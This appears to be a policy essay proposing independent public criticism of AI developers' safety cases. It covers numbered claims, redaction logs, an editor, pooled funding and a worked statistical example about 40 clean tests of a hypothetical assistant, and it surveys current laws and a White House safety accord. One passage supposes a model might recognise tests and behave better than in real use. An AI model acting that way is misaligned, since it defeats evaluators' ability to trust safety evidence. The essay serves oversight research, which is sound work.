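| Numbered claims | Reviewers' experience with DeepMind's safety case | Whether developers would respond with vaguer claims |
| Redaction log | Economic theory, and METR's check of five redactions | Whether an outsider can tell a good reason from an excuse |
| Critics chosen by an outsider | Randomised experiments on forensic experts | Whether AI reviewers are as easily swayed |
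| Severity grades | Counts from METR's reviews and OpenAI's list of advice | Whether grading causes better replies |
| Deadline for reply | Case histories of slow responses | The number of days |
| Editor who judges replies | Case histories, and the contrast between journal referees and letter-writers | Whether a company would care about the editor's verdict |
| Record of changes | METR's paired reviews | Whether it leads to more changes or only makes them visible |

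Numbering the claims helps only if they are precise enough to be shown false. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety policies, no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". A critic can't refute the claim that a risk is acceptable. The office should therefore send back any claim that lacks a number or another condition a reader could check.

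Choosing critics independently has the best experimental support, because forensic experts' scores shifted depending on which side they worked for, even though they were assigned to sides at random. But those experiments didn't test selection by a neutral body, which could have its own favourites.

The procedure includes a second critic, who sees nothing private, because confidentiality restricts what the first can say. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of private information and, outside official statements, to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that a certain company "has nothing that comes close to this level of capability". These rules help persuade companies to grant access. A critic without access isn't bound by them and can say publicly anything the published text supports.

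The severity grade should record separately whether the published argument would still support the claim if the objection were right and whether the critic believes the claim is false. METR's labels in its May 2026 review combined these judgments.

The editor is the least tested part of this procedure. Journal referees get far more changes made than letter-writers do, but a journal editor can reject the manuscript, whereas the editor in this procedure couldn't block a release. The mark "not established" would put the burden of proof on the developer, where it should be according to Shin's theory, but it would hurt the developer only if customers, insurers or regulators took it into account.

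The editor would only have to decide whether a reply deals with the objection, not whether the model is safe. Someone with general scientific training could often do this, especially if the critics and the developer first listed the facts they agreed on, as experts do before giving concurrent evidence in court.

An editor employed by a government agency might hesitate to embarrass a company that the administration supports, even if the agency is formally independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to a White House office. A fixed term and a salary that neither the government nor a developer can cut would give the editor more protection.

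### Zero dangerous answers in 40 tests

Suppose Heron's developer releases a chat assistant, Egret. Claim 7 in Egret's system card is that it almost never gives dangerous help to someone trying to make a chemical weapon. As evidence, the developer reports that testers asked for such help 40 times and got no dangerous answers.

A critic asks how high the true rate could be. If each request has the same independent chance *p* of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of seeing none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

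*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 40 tests this is 7.2%. (Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.) A model that gave dangerous answers 2% of the time would pass all 40 tests in 45% of cases, so the card's evidence doesn't support "almost never". The public record might then look like this:

| Working day | Entry |
|---|---|
| 0 | Claim 7, with 0 dangerous answers in 40 tests. |
| 8 | Objection 7.1, serious: the tests rule out only rates above about 7%. The critic does not assert that the claim is false. |
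| 8 | Objection 7.2, serious: testers made each request once, in plain words, unlike a determined user. |
| 11 | The developer accepts objection 7.1 and registers a plan for 400 new tests, promising to publish every result. |
| 23 | The developer reports 0 dangerous answers in the 400 new tests. With the first 40, the upper bound is about 0.7%. The card now gives this figure beside the claim. It promises tests with repeated requests for the next model. |
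| 29 | The editor finds the reply to 7.1 adequate and keeps 7.2 open. Claim 7 stays "not established" for determined users. |

The response to objection 7.1 is grade 4 on the outcome scale because the developer added evidence and kept its conclusion. If the developer had printed the 7% bound without running more tests, the response would have been grade 3. The critic needed only the number 40 and no private data.

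Registering the plan on day 11 prevents a developer from quietly running several batches of tests and reporting only the best one. If the true rate were 0.5%, a batch of 400 tests would show a rate of zero 13% of the time. A developer that ran five batches would have about an even chance of getting at least one such result to report.

Developers also have a reason not to run more tests. If one of the 400 new answers had been dangerous, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers would have been about 1.1%, which is still much stronger evidence of safety than the original card offered. But the reported number of dangerous answers would have risen from zero to one. Readers who look only at the count reward developers for testing less, so the office should require developers to print the bound beside the count on every card.

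The new tests leave several questions open:

- Real users can try again. A rate of 0.5% per attempt is compatible with 440 clean tests, and would give someone who made 100 independent attempts a 39% chance of at least one dangerous answer.
- The tests may not be independent. If the 400 new requests were ten rewordings each of the original 40, and Egret treated every rewording alike, the bound would still be about 7%.
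- The grading may be unreliable. If the graders missed half of all dangerous answers, the bound would be 1.4% instead of 0.7%.
- Egret might recognise the requests as tests and behave better than it would in real use. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

Even if the tests were perfect, a bound of 0.7% might be too high for a catastrophic harm. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. At that point it would probably learn more from testing its other safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous answers before the user sees them.

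### What existing rules give a critic

Current laws and proposals cover parts of this procedure, but they mostly concern auditors and evaluators. None of the five in the table requires a developer to respond publicly to a critic.

| | Access to private data or systems | Right to publish | Right to a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Yes, for auditors | In summary or redacted form | No |
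| EU code of practice | Yes, for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yes, after a limited delay | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No special right | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No special right | No |
| White House accord | Unspecified, for an auditor the company hires | None announced | No, though a board committee should make sure problems are fixed |

Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At level 2, they use more private information and examine risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything important, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier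 AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Under this proposal, the company would have a structured opportunity to correct the auditor's factual errors, but the critic would have no right to an answer from the company. Boards and executives would see the full audit, while the public might get a redacted one.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code, published in July 2025, also commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, signatories must give some evaluators free access to their models and may not retaliate against them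 for publishing findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days. This is the strongest right to publish among the five, but it protects people who test models, and a critic who disputes the reasoning in a safety case may need internal records rather than access to the model.

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring a redaction log. If a developer redacts a document that the law requires it to publish, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. No outsider has to check the reasons. The law's fines for violating a safety framework may also be hard to apply. Stelling and colleagues point out that it's unclear what counts as a violation, and many frameworks use wording such as "may consider", which is hard to violate.

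New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. These laws give critics more to read but don't give them a way to get developers to respond.

The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

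- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law, and that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had previously promised them.

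*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed in December to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

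Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to assess them, or agree on a scope that leaves out the major risks. Desai's firm sells assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements, but her criticism is easy to check against the two-page text.

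Like the editor, the board committee should make sure that someone deals with each problem. But its members have duties to the company, and the accord as reported doesn't require them to publish anything. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could adopt a rule on public replies without waiting for legislation.

### Paying and protecting critics

If each developer paid its own critics, the critics would depend on it for work. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently explore alternatives to this arrangement. They also propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction.

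With a pooled fund, no company would pay its own critics directly. Suppose six developers each publish four safety documents a year. Two critics spend 10 days each on every document and an editor spends 5, all at $1,000 a day. That would cost $25,000 per document and $600,000 a year, or $100,000 per company. The budget for each document wouldn't pay for an assessment like METR's of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, which took about 138 working days.

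A company that disliked the editor's decisions could still stop contributing to a voluntary fund, so the office would need several years' funding in advance or a compulsory levy. The levy could be modelled on the fees that listed companies in the United States pay to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

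Bounties could bring in critics the office hadn't thought of. Developers' existing bounties mostly reward people who get past a safeguard. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that defeated its biological safeguards on every question in a test set. A critic who pointed out that 40 tests were too few to support a safety claim would have earned nothing. The office could instead pay for any serious objection that the editor upheld, even if it showed only that a claim was unproven.

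The two chosen critics should receive a fixed fee, which serves the same purpose as the base fee in the ERROR programme, and bounties should only supplement it. An open bounty would attract complaints written by AI. The editor could ignore any that didn't both cite a numbered claim and show which step failed, though sorting them would still take time.

A legal safe harbour protects people from lawsuits or other penalties if they follow agreed rules. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours for auditors who follow established best practices, as long as someone remains liable for harm. A safe harbour for commentators should cover honest mistakes but not leaks of confidential text.

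A safe harbour wouldn't stop other people from suing, so the fund should also pay for critics' legal defence. If each of 48 appointments a year carried a 1% chance of a lawsuit costing $300,000, the expected cost would be $144,000 a year. Nobody knows the real chance, but in an unlucky year a fund can cover legal costs that would bankrupt an individual.

Because the office appoints the critics, a developer can't quietly exclude one by no longer inviting them. The other two measures don't protect against this.

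### Objections to the procedure

Developers may object that they release models too quickly for this procedure, and six weeks of commentary after a release can't prevent harm in the first week. If a model might be catastrophically dangerous, critics would have to read the document before release. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found that even a first reading exposed many of its problems. For other models, slower criticism can still be useful because developers reuse their arguments. A developer that learns to report the upper bound for Egret can do so for every later model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. The editor's decisions could work the same way.

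A second worry is that the details would help attackers or rival companies. Objection 7.1 needed no secret information, and many others wouldn't need any. For those that do, a small organisation can take precautions, as METR does. It has six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, lets only the people working on an evaluation see the model's output, and keeps a log of slips and near misses. These measures make a leak less likely but can't rule it out, and each additional reader adds a little risk. The office should therefore let only one critic see the full text and exclude people who work for competitors.

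Commercial secrets also lose value with time, so each commercial redaction in the log could expire, perhaps after two years. The developer would then have to publish the passage or justify keeping it secret. Readers could see from the published passages whether the redacted material was less favourable to the developer than what was originally disclosed, as the disclosure models predict.

Critics may also have loyalties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. Others have worked for developers or hope to. Banning everyone with such ties would exclude many people who understand the subject. The office could instead publish each critic's ties, draw names by lot from a varied list, and avoid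 appointing two critics with the same background. The developer could reject one name per document, but not choose the replacement. These steps wouldn't guarantee a fair critic, but fairness matters less for objections that anyone can check, such as the arithmetic about 40 tests.

The most serious objection is that companies would publish less, since a developer that makes 30 precise claims gives critics far more to attack than one that publishes a page of reassurance. The standard list of questions is meant to prevent this. If a developer doesn't answer a question, the editor records "no claim made", so a vague document ends up with a worse record than a detailed one with a few flaws. The list also lets readers know what a developer could have disclosed, as Milgrom's buyers did.

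The list can't help if a developer refuses to take part or publishes nothing. Laws such as SB 53 require companies to publish some information, but a company can comply with very general statements. A trial could help show whether the procedure would produce better documents or emptier ones. The office could accept documents from volunteer companies, choose half of the documents at random for commentary, and compare the number of precise claims, redactions and later revisions in each group. With 24 documents a year, the trial might take several years to detect anything but a large effect. Companies might also write all their documents more carefully because any of them could be chosen, and the comparison would miss that benefit.
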